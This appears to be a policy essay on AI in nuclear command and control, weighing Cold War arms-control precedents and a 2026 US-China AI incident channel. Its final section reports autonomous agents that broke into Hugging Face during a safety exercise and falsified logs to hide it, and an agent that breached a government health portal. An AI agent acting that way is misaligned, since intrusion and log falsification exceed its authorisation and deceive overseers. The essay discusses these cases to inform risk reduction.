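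They examined the signals that an explosion gives off, including sound waves, radioactive debris, seismic waves and radio pulses. In a joint report, they concluded that about 170 land stations and ten ships, together with inspections of suspicious events, could detect and identify explosions down to about five kilotons, roughly a third of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

The report quickly led to negotiations. Eisenhower offered talks the day after the conference ended, and they opened on 31 October. The experts had given the diplomats a common vocabulary and the outline of a control system to negotiate over. In early November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing, and the pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961.

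The experts had very little data on underground explosions, which can look like earthquakes on a seismograph. After further underground tests in October 1958, American scientists concluded that the proposed network would confuse the two much more often than the report implied. Soviet negotiators regarded the report as settled and resisted reopening it. The experts had also left open how many inspections there should be, and disputes over inspection continued for years.

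In August 1963 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allowed underground tests and set up no monitoring stations or inspections, so each party relied on its own equipment to detect violations. This fits the awareness-first argument in one respect, because the ban covered roughly those tests that the parties agreed could be detected.

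The test-ban case is poor evidence that the experts' study was a precondition. American aircraft had picked up debris from the first Soviet test in 1949, so both sides had reason to know that atmospheric tests were hard to hide. The Soviet Union announced in March 1958, before the experts met, that it would suspend its own tests, and the joint pause began without any control system. The study probably made negotiations more likely, but even that is uncertain. The governments commissioned it because they were already considering a ban, and that interest might have led them to negotiate anyway.

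The experts also had a much narrower task than today's advocates of awareness usually propose. They studied only whether states could detect nuclear tests, not whether testing was dangerous, and they finished in under eight weeks. Su and colleagues suggest a study under UN auspices that would ask governments for their views on the main risks of AI in nuclear systems. That could reveal hidden differences between governments, but it would have no natural end point, and the technology would change during the study. New data upset the experts' conclusions within months, even though the physics of a nuclear explosion stayed the same after 1958.

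### When study becomes delay

A demand for common understanding is easier to abuse than a study with a specific question. Russia makes such a demand when it calls talks on AI governance frameworks premature.

Su and colleagues report that, in UN discussions of autonomous weapons, Russia has also called it inappropriate to discuss "forms and degrees of human involvement". Its diplomats have long argued there that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that the subject belongs in the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Russia does not reject every discussion, however, and has joined China in calling for multilateral work on military AI in connection with the talks on autonomous weapons.

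This argument is partly reasonable. States lack agreed definitions, and rules for a technology that few officials understand could ban something harmless and miss something dangerous. Su and colleagues themselves describe the conversation on responsible military AI as dominated by the West so far. Governments that join it late must accept terms others wrote or spend effort renegotiating them.

Russia's positions block each other. Discussing the forms and degrees of human involvement is one of the main ways states could reach a common understanding of human control. If they must share that understanding before holding the discussions needed to reach it, talks on limits will never begin.

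Russian officers also seem to understand enough about AI for a crude limit on its use. In December 2024 Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because his forces had not yet fully studied AI even for some routine operations. The word "currently" leaves room for this position to change. Some of Moscow's reluctance to give up any use of AI may come from not having decided what it wants from the technology. Su and colleagues note that some analysts suspect Russia of seeking a strategic advantage.

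A government's public statements cannot establish why it wants more study first. It is more practical to check whether the government will say what the study should answer, who should carry it out and when it should end. The two sides in 1958 largely did so, though they disagreed about what would follow the study.

### What a government can do alone

A government can improve its own understanding whatever its rivals do. One method is the fail-safe review, which the United States carried out in 2022. Su and colleagues recommend that future reviews also cover failures of AI models and threats to information security.

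The European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (2024) offers governments a more detailed checklist, pairing each recommended safeguard with open questions for a state to ask itself. For example, it recommends fail-safe reviews, then asks whether the state repeats them as technology and threats change, and what it does with the findings of earlier ones. To guard against overreliance, it asks whether there are measurable signs that operators depend too heavily on automated output. It also recommends realistic exercises and proficiency tests so that operators learn to resist automation bias and recognise a hacked system.

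The Federation of American Scientists memo is more specific about testing. It recommends that American agencies measure how often a model produces false content under realistic conditions, using data that may have to be classified. It also recommends that they stage mock attacks on the system and observe operators using it when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. Payne's deadline results suggest that the models need testing under pressure too. The memo would apply stricter oversight where a mistake could lead to escalation. Early warning would therefore get more oversight than simulations of ageing warheads, because an early-warning error could contribute to a war, while a simulation model might leak secrets.

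A careless government could complete the European Leadership Network's self-assessment and change nothing, because the questions have no pass mark and no outsider has to see the answers. One of the network's proposed pledges would keep AI-enabled systems out of NC3 unless they are "reliable, transparent, and trustworthy", but each state would judge that for itself. Self-assessment can still help a careful government, whatever other states do. If reviewers find that two warning systems share a fault and engineers fix it, false alarms become less dangerous even if no rival ever hears of the repair.

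The framework lists pledges alongside assessments and does not require either to come first. Durkalec and colleagues suggest a loose order, in which a state's own assessments "can highlight opportunities" for dialogue, political commitments and binding agreements. It is plausible that assessments improve the chances of such steps, because officials who have seen their own software fail know what to ask a rival to check. However, those officials also know about a weakness they would rather hide from the rival.

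## Transparency before or after trust

Officials who find a fault in their own warning system could tell a rival that they review such systems, describe how they test them, or hand over the test that the system failed. Announcing the reviews gives away almost nothing, but an enemy might learn from the failed test how to blind the system. People who disagree about whether transparency should come before or after trust often have different disclosures in mind.

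### What each disclosure gives away

The table runs roughly from the least revealing form of transparency to the most.

| Form | Example for AI in NC3 | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Declared policy | People will make every decision on nuclear use | What the government wants others to believe it intends |
| Doctrine | Whether forces may launch on warning, and which checks officers must make first | How the government plans to act in a crisis |
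| Notice of activities | Advance word of a missile launch or a command exercise | When and where something will happen |
| Testing standards | The conditions under which warning software must work before officers use it | What the government considers good enough |
| System design | The model, its training data, the sensor links and the alarm thresholds | How the system could fail |

Governments most often choose to declare a policy, as in the 2022 pledge on human control. Su and colleagues propose similar national declarations on AI, and a UN resolution also calls for something similar. Such documents contain nothing an attacker could use, but little that would reassure a worried rival.

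Doctrine is more useful to both. If a government published a rule that officers must check raw radar data before passing on an alarm, a rival that feared automation bias would have some reason to worry less. But governments deliberately keep parts of their doctrine vague. In *Information-based Arms Control and Sino-American Trust*, Ford (2012) points out that if a state spelled out exactly when it would use nuclear weapons, it might give its adversary a "roadmap" of actions the adversary could take without provoking a nuclear response.

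Giving notice of a launch takes little effort and can prevent a false alarm. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a rocket rise off the Norwegian coast and reported a possible American missile, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. It was a research rocket for studying the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. If software takes over more of the classification of launches, someone will have to make sure that notices reach the software too.

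A government reveals much less to a rival by publishing its testing standards than by publishing test results. A rival learns very little from a rule that warning software must keep working when any one satellite fails, but would learn which missile to use from a report that the software misses one in ten low-flying cruise missiles. Su and colleagues place common safety and performance standards after national declarations.

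Keeping the design of command and warning systems secret helps protect a state's second-strike capability. An attacker who can deceive or cut off the command system may not need to find every missile, because the order to launch them will come too late or not at all. Many warning procedures lose their value once a rival knows them, whereas a silo is still hard to destroy after a rival has photographed it. If a system raises the alarm only when a satellite and a radar agree, an attacker who knows this needs to blind only one of them. Machine learning increases this danger because an attacker who obtained the model could test deceptive inputs in private until one worked.

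Disclosing the design might not even reassure the rival. Su and colleagues cite Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai specialist in cyberspace governance, who worries that the opacity of AI in facilities such as nuclear control systems will make a government doubt its own system's decisions in an emergency. If a government's own engineers don't understand the system, the government can't explain it to others. So declared policy, parts of doctrine, notices, and testing standards without test results are plausible forms of transparency for NC3, but disclosing the design is not.

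### The case for openness first

Ford, a former American official, presented his paper at a conference in Beijing sponsored by the People's Liberation Army. He begins by claiming that governments that know little about a rival prepare for something close to the worst case. In the late 1950s, many American leaders believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles and called for a build-up to close the "missile gap". Photographs from U-2 spy planes helped to correct the estimates, and in 1961 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara admitted that there was no gap. Ford argues that if Moscow had hidden its programme better, the Americans would have built even more missiles and Soviet secrecy would have left the Soviet Union worse off.

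He also claims that states can be open without making themselves vulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged data and accepted inspections even for mobile missiles, whose survival depends on the other side not knowing where they are. These claims support an order of measures only if governments that fear each other less are more willing to accept limits.

The missile gap supports the claim that ignorance is dangerous, but it only weakly supports voluntary disclosure, because the Soviet Union disclosed nothing and American pilots took the photographs without permission. Most of the data exchanges and inspections for mobile missiles came with the treaties of 1987 and 1991 that banned or limited the missiles, and by then the two sides had arsenals of comparable size. These cases show that openness can be safe between equals who have agreed on limits, but they don't show whether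 it is safe earlier or for the weaker side.

Ford thinks the primary purpose of arms control is to provide information, and that limits are valuable largely because they narrow the range of forces a rival might have. In his view, the inspections and data exchanges under New START, the 2010 US–Russian treaty, were probably worth more than its ceilings. If he is right, there is good reason to seek transparency early even if it never leads to a limit.

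### The Chinese case for trust first

Chinese officials and scholars have long held that trust should come before transparency. They use "trust" to mean, roughly, confidence that the other side will not exploit what it learns. They argue that a country with a small arsenal depends on its rival being unsure how many weapons it has and where they are, so an honest account of its forces could help the stronger side plan a disarming first strike. The stronger side risks much less by publishing the same facts about its own forces.

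The next premise is that the United States is hostile enough for this to matter. Fu Cong, then head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, told the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* in 2020 that American "hostile policies" obliged China to keep some ambiguity about its arsenal, according to Kinling Lo of the *South China Morning Post*. He said China would join arms control talks only if the United States committed to reducing its arsenal to about China's level.

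China still supports some transparency. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) states that "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance" in present conditions. It presents China's policy of no first use, a promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, as the most practical transparency measure. It also says that disclosure should be voluntary, take account of each country's security, and be "conducive to strategic mutual trust". Read closely, this wording makes trust the purpose of transparency rather than a precondition for it.

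Officials have been stricter in conversation. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary (2024), their message was that China and the United States should stabilise their political relationship before taking on nuclear issues. Liu Chong, a Chinese security scholar, suggests in the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* that China can consider confidence-building measures with the United States in cyberspace, outer space, at sea and in the air as the gap between their military capabilities narrows. He wants the two countries to start from general principles and keep the details flexible, because the balance of power is changing. But he also proposes specific steps to prevent misunderstanding, such as having American conventional missiles fly on different trajectories from nuclear ones so that China can tell them apart.

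If the narrowing gap is the deciding factor, the wait could be long. Clarke (2025) raises the possibility that China will consider arms control with the United States only after reaching at least parity. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes China's arsenal growing from roughly 600 warheads now to around 1,500 by 2035. That would be well under half of the present American stockpile of about 3,700, but close to the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed each side. Whether it counts as parity would depend on who was judging and on what the United States had built by then.

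The claim about weakness is persuasive for warheads and missile locations, but which side is weaker matters less for AI in NC3. Washington would be as unwilling as Beijing to reveal its alarm thresholds, and parity in warheads would not change that. A weak state also does not expose itself by publishing a policy on human control or the conditions of a software test. The Chinese argument is therefore a good reason to keep designs secret, probably permanently, but almost no reason to delay less sensitive disclosures.

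An obvious reply to the premise about hostility is that secrecy also produces hostility. Ford told his Chinese audience that China's opacity made it look like an adversary that Pentagon planners had to prepare for. *Want an explanation for China's nuclear build-up?*, an Australian commentary in The Strategist, makes the same complaint about the 2025 white paper. It warns that China's refusal to acknowledge the growth of its forces will deepen insecurity and could contribute to an arms race. Both sides may be right, in which case each government is waiting for the other to go first.

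The Chinese case has the most trouble with intentions. In July 2024 China proposed that the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise one another not to use nuclear weapons first. Alberque (2025) called the proposal a non-starter for the other four and said they should insist on more transparency about China's arsenal instead. Critics of no-first-use pledges usually object that a leader can abandon one in a crisis without outsiders knowing until it is too late.

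For NC3, the problem remains even if the leader is sincere. The Chinese government writes in the white paper that it is improving its early warning, command and control, and capacity for rapid response. Su and colleagues quote Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's missile force, who said in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons landed. Such a launch is consistent with no first use if the warning is real, but if the warning is false, China will have used nuclear weapons first while believing it was keeping its promise. Even a rival that trusted China's intentions would therefore need to know something about how China checks its warnings.

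China also discloses less about its intentions than its own standard seems to require. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) found only a limited explanation of why China is expanding its forces on such a scale. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, describes China as "selectively embracing transparency" on its own terms. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, is more sympathetic and thinks detailed openness about the arsenal was never likely and not necessarily desirable. That is a fair defence of keeping numbers and locations secret, but it does not cover the reasons for a build-up, which concern intentions and policy.

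China's conduct is some evidence against the strict version, in which relations must improve before nuclear issues come up. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan. In September it gave several countries, including the United States, advance notice of an intercontinental missile test over the Pacific. In November Xi joined Biden in the statement on human control. China thus notified a rival of an activity and declared a policy on AI before relations had stabilised in any deep sense, and both steps fit the milder position in the white paper. China has given more revealing notices to Russia, a friendlier country, under a formal agreement to notify each other of missile and rocket launches.

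### Europe from 1955 to 1992

Europe provides a longer test, because rivals there tried openness both before and after they trusted each other. At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air. Khrushchev dismissed the plan, known as Open Skies, as espionage. The Soviet Union had far fewer nuclear weapons and bombers than the United States, and accepting would have revealed its weakness. The Chinese argument about the weaker side, made sixty years later, is the same. The refusal kept Soviet territory hidden from the air for less than a year, because U-2 flights over it began in July 1956.

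The next attempt was much more modest. In August 1975, 35 states, including the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every other European country, signed the Helsinki Final Act. Among other things, they agreed to tell one another about large military exercises. In September 1986 the same states adopted the Stockholm Document, which made the rules stricter.

| | Helsinki Final Act (1975) | Stockholm Document (1986) |
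|---|---|---|
| Exercises that require notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Foreign observers | Host decides whether to invite them | Host must invite them from 17,000 troops |
| Inspection on demand | None | Up to three a year in each country, with no right of refusal |
| Soviet territory covered | A strip 250 km deep along its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |

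Under the Stockholm rules, a state that suspected its neighbour of hiding an exercise could ask to inspect. The neighbour then had 36 hours to admit a team of up to four inspectors, who could look around for 48 hours. American officers carried out the first such inspection on Soviet soil in August 1987, near Minsk. The rules also set a modest limit on exercises, as states promised not to hold any with more than 75,000 troops unless they had announced them more than a year ahead.

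Limits on the forces themselves followed in November 1990, when the 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The parties exchanged detailed lists of their equipment and had to admit inspectors to declared sites. In the first 120 days, each state had to accept a number of inspections equal to a fifth of its declared units and sites. Hosts could keep inspectors out of rooms with no door wider than two metres, which protected offices and documents without letting a state hide tanks.

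States began with notices, moved on to observers and inspections, and finished with deep cuts, which looks like a success for putting openness first. But the two alliances had been negotiating separately over troop cuts in central Europe since 1973, and those talks got nowhere for fifteen years, partly because Western governments counted some 150,000 more Warsaw Pact soldiers than the East admitted to. The Helsinki notices did not settle that dispute. In 1981, when relations were bad, Moscow gave notice of its very large *Zapad* exercise but left out details such as the number of troops.

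After a decade in which notices alone had achieved little, the Soviet leadership changed. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and in August 1986 his government accepted on-site inspection at the Stockholm talks, which had been stuck for most of the time since opening in 1984. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 men whatever the West did. The Warsaw Pact published figures for its forces the following month, and negotiations on the conventional forces treaty opened in March 1989. By the time the parties signed it, communist governments had fallen across eastern Europe. The inspections, the published figures and the cuts all came within five years of Gorbachev taking power.

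Openness did contribute something. The treaty's negotiators adopted the area that the Stockholm Document covered, and officers on both sides had already learned that they could admit foreign inspectors without disaster. The troop dispute also suggests that rivals cannot agree on numerical ceilings until they have credible figures. If Gorbachev's generals accepted cuts partly because inspections had calmed them, my reading of the dates gives politics too much credit. We cannot know whether they would have accepted the cuts without Stockholm.

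Open Skies came last. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, and 25 states signed a treaty in March 1992, more than a year after the limits on conventional forces. A party had to give 72 hours' notice before flying an unarmed observation aircraft over another, and its cameras could be no sharper than 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck. Hosts could not close off areas for reasons of national security. The treaty entered into force in 2002. Openness in this case followed both trust and limits, and when trust between the United States and Russia collapsed, the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

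The troop thresholds in the European rules also fit NC3 badly. In November 1983, NATO staffs practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet intelligence watched anxiously and some Soviet aircraft went on alert, though historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war. A command exercise involves headquarters and radio messages, with few troops in the field, so a threshold of 25,000 or even 13,000 soldiers would not catch it. A useful notice rule for NC3 would have to cover the type of activity, whatever its size.

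### False disclosure

Observers can count soldiers but cannot see whether a computer or a general will give the order to fire. A government could therefore lie about AI in its nuclear forces. It might try to reassure others by claiming human control that it has given up, or to frighten them by claiming automation that it lacks.

There is a precedent for frightening people with imaginary weapons. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, when he had only a handful that could reach the United States. His boasts fed American fears of a missile gap and contributed to the American build-up. By contrast, the Soviet Union did have Perimetr but kept quiet about it, and the West learned the details only after the Cold War.

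In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation would make a nuclear threat more effective. A threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed opponent is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. That consequence doesn't affect a computer's decision unless someone programs it to, so a leader who hands over the decision may be more convincing. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

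In September 2023, 800 members of the public read about either an automated nuclear threat or an ordinary one. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than the others did, and the chance of an accidental launch over 13 points higher. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about the ordinary threat. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, automation did not significantly increase support for military spending or opposition to nuclear disarmament.

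In February 2024, a second public sample of about 1,060 people read a milder text that omitted the statement that a computer would have the final say. They still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. In October 2024, 117 members of parliament read both versions of the threat in random order. They were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat, although they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both cases.

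This combination is odd, since the theory was that people would back down because they believed the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought that retreat would be easier to explain to voters. The sample was so small that the combination could also be due to chance, and members who saw both versions could have guessed what the researchers were comparing. The results are reasonable evidence that automation can make a threat somewhat more effective, but they are not a good guide to what a prime minister would do.

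Every participant in the experiment read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and those in the automated group read that the system was switched on, so the results are not evidence that a bluff would work. In the researchers' later article, Schwartz and Horowitz reason that a state might gain by pretending to have such a system, because it would get the bargaining advantage without the risk of an accident. They add that the target need not be certain the claim is true. If the effect on belief grew in proportion to confidence in the claim, which is only an assumption, a public that thought it 50 per cent likely to be true would raise its estimate of the chance of nuclear use by about 6 points instead of 12.3. A leader caught bluffing would also find it harder to make the next threat believable.

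An honest government would also have trouble proving that people are in charge. Schwartz and Horowitz think states would be very unlikely to share the source code of an automated launch system, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. The same fear would stop a government from opening its software as proof.

A reassuring statement is more informative when a dishonest government would be less likely to make it. Suppose analysts think there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival keeps people in control, and assume that it would always say so if it did. If a rival that had secretly automated control would make the same declaration nine times out of ten, hearing it should raise the analysts' confidence only to 82 per cent. If the risk of exposure cut that to three times out of ten, their confidence should rise to 93 per cent.

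The disclosures that are safe enough to make early are also the easiest to fake, which is a problem for putting openness first. It is at least as serious a problem for the Chinese position, which puts the most weight on declared intentions. Early declarations may still do some good by giving leaders more to lose if they lie later. A leader who has publicly promised human control and then claims in a crisis to have automated the launch admits breaking that promise and invites the suspicion that the new claim is also false. Russia has made no such public promise.

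## Cooperation between rivals without prior limits

Rivals can cooperate in some ways without believing each other's declarations. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between their governments, which required less of them than later arrangements did. At the time, no treaty limited either side's nuclear weapons anywhere except Antarctica, and neither side had opened its forces to inspection.

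### What each kind needs in advance

Crisis communication relies on a link that leaders or their staffs can use at short notice. Agreed conduct during incidents covers what each side does when something goes wrong, such as warning the other about a missile that has gone off course. In joint technical work on safety, specialists from both countries exchange methods or examine a problem together.

| | Shared understanding | Openness | Restraint |
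|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communication | War could start by mistake, and neither side wants that | Who will answer, and on what equipment | None |
| Agreed conduct during incidents | What counts as an incident | Particular events, soon after or before they happen | Giving up some threatening or ambiguous behaviour |
| Joint technical work on safety | Which problem both sides have | Methods, and sometimes details of real systems | Not exploiting what the other side reveals |

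Of the forms of cooperation, agreed conduct comes closest to a limit. Two governments could cooperate by promising to notify each other whenever an AI agent broke into a nuclear network. If they also promised never to send an agent into such a network, they would be agreeing on a limit at the same time.

### The hotline

Messages travelled slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October 1962 reached the American embassy in Moscow in the late afternoon, and the State Department did not have all of it until nearly twelve hours later. On 28 October, Khrushchev had Radio Moscow broadcast his decision to withdraw the missiles because the usual route would have taken too long.

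American diplomats had proposed better communications in April 1962, before the crisis, but as part of a plan for general disarmament that had little chance of success. After the crisis, the two governments agreed on the idea separately. The line opened on 30 August 1963. It was a teleprinter link by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language, so translators at the other end could work from an exact text. For encryption, both used a commercial machine with random key tapes, which they delivered through their embassies, so neither had to reveal anything about its own ciphers.

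The hotline's first serious use came on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Washington and Moscow exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that carrier aircraft were on their way to investigate, so that Soviet forces nearby would not misread the flights. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to threaten military action. In the Middle East crisis of October 1973, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent a similar threat through his ambassador instead.

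The creation of the hotline refutes the claim that rivals need limits, or openness about their forces, before they can cooperate, though nobody can show that the hotline prevented a war. The rivals did need a basic awareness of the risk, which they got from the Cuban Missile Crisis without any joint study. The case that the hotline led to limits is weaker. The Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed in early August, before the line opened, and the same improvement in relations probably produced both.

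### Accidents and collisions

When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969, the negotiators found accidents an easier subject than missiles. On 30 September 1971 the two governments signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, nearly eight months before the first SALT limits. They promised to:

- maintain and improve safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, "as it deems necessary" in each party's case
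- notify each other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war, and try to make the weapon harmless
- notify each other immediately if warning systems detected unidentified objects, or showed signs of interference, in a way that could create a risk of nuclear war
- give advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond their own territory in the other's direction

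Neither side had to explain how its safeguards worked. The promise about warning systems is the closest Cold War precedent for AI in NC3, and it would cover false detections by machine learning as well as by older software.

The launch notices became routine, but there is little evidence that the emergency promises worked. After the American false alarm of 9 November 1979, Brezhnev complained in a letter to President Jimmy Carter, and Moscow seems to have learned of the alarm from the press. The Soviet government kept quiet about its own false alarm of September 1983, which became public only in the 1990s. Either government could have argued that it owed no notice because its officers had soon judged the alarm false. Each side also decided for itself whether an event created a risk of war, and a government embarrassed by a failure has good reason to decide that there was no such risk. Some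 notices may also have been given but remain secret.

American and Soviet warships were having accidents that neither side could hide. In May 1967, Soviet ships collided with the American destroyer *Walker* twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and they signed the Incidents at Sea agreement on 25 May 1972, the day before they signed the SALT limits. The agreement required commanders to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals and stop simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. It set no minimum distance between ships and did not require either navy to disclose where its fleet was. Officers sent complaints through naval attachés and met every year to review them.

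American naval officers credited the agreement with making dangerous encounters rarer. Better relations could explain some of the early improvement, but not why it lasted into the early 1980s, when relations were very bad. But the agreement did not cover where ships could sail. In February 1988, Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right to pass through Soviet territorial waters.

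Both sides know when their ships collide, but when software fails inside a warning centre, usually only the state that owns it knows, so its rival can't raise the failure at an annual meeting. An AI agreement modelled on the naval one would therefore work better for failures that cross a border, such as an intrusion, than for false alarms that officers catch in time.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

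In the early 1980s the US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner promoted crisis centres where American and Soviet officers would work together. Under a less ambitious agreement of 15 September 1987, each government set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in its own capital with its own staff, and a satellite link carried text and images between them. The centres opened in April 1988 to handle routine notices, starting with those for missile launches. The governments continued to use the hotline and diplomats for crises.

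The centres have been well used, with the United States and Russia exchanging more than 25,000 notices under New START alone. But most of those notices concerned weapons that the treaty restricted, so the centres depended heavily on limits. The governments agreed to set up the centres less than three months before signing their treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, when negotiations on that treaty were already far advanced.

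The centres could also take on a new problem without a new weapons treaty. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use them for questions about serious cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used the link to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. The warning is evidence that the link worked, but not that Russia heeded it. Such a link can help clear up misunderstandings, but the interference was deliberate.

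### Sharing the idea of a lock

A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without a code. American officials wanted such locks in the early 1960s because allied forces in Europe had American nuclear weapons close at hand, sometimes with a single American sentry guarding them. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons in Europe.

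The United States then let the Soviet Union know about the idea, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been as dangerous to Americans as one of their own. Accounts date this anywhere from 1961 to 1963, partly because they count different steps, such as the debate in Washington, public remarks and private conversations with Soviet scientists. The most definite date is December 1962, when John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan. From then on, anyone in Moscow could have read about the principle. Soviet weapons later had comparable locks, but it is unclear how much the Americans contributed.

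This required no agreement, trust or Soviet disclosure. It was safe because the Americans disclosed the lock's purpose but kept its design secret. Technical details are harder to share. In the 1990s China reportedly asked for American help with such locks, and the Clinton administration refused. American and Chinese weapons laboratories ended their exchanges on subjects such as protecting nuclear material after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing warhead designs.

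Engineers can share much of what they know about AI safety without describing any particular system. American specialists could tell Chinese ones, for example, that a model's advice changes under a deadline, or that a display merging satellite and radar data can hide an error common to both. Joint tests of real warning software would reveal far more about each country's systems.

One argument against sharing even general ideas is that a government with safer weapons may feel free to disperse them or keep them on higher alert. The same could happen with AI if better-tested warning software made leaders more willing to launch on warning. Still, it would be odd to want a rival's warning software to stay unreliable in the hope that its leaders will be more cautious.

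### A channel for AI incidents

At the end of a summit in Washington on 25 September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match almost phrase for phrase. The United States called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both gave the purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Both promised "a bilateral communication channel", for "SI incidents" in the American text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one. The United States expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and China "in November 2026".

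"Super intelligence" (SI) is President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as translated in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The term is harmless while both sides treat it as a synonym for AI. It would matter if an official later took "SI" to mean only the most powerful systems, because that reading could exclude the software that classifies objects in an early-warning network, which may be quite a simple model.

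Before the summit, the two sides had already discussed how to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). Events that summer made the need for notification much easier to explain. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

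In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way. An intrusion into NC3 would be especially dangerous, because a state might expect one just before a first strike. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the dialogue for Washington, mentioned uncontrollable agents as a possible topic, along with the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

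Such a channel needs more preparation than the 1963 hotline did. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. The Hugging Face attack illustrates the first problem. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A government that relied on OpenAI would have had no explanation for a week, which would have been far too long if the target had been a nuclear command network.

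The choice of threshold matters just as much. Triolo thought an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that copied a few files from a warning network without damaging anything would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. The lower threshold is better for NC3, because much of the danger comes from how the other side interprets an intrusion. Chan's Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson said news of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both leaders.

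A state could also abuse the channel by describing a deliberate intrusion as an accident. A partial remedy could follow the 1971 agreement, which requires the owner of a weapon involved in an accident to try to make it harmless. A government that reported a runaway agent could likewise be required to shut it down and identify the access it had gained. The rival could check some of this on its own network, so it would not have to rely entirely on the other government's report.

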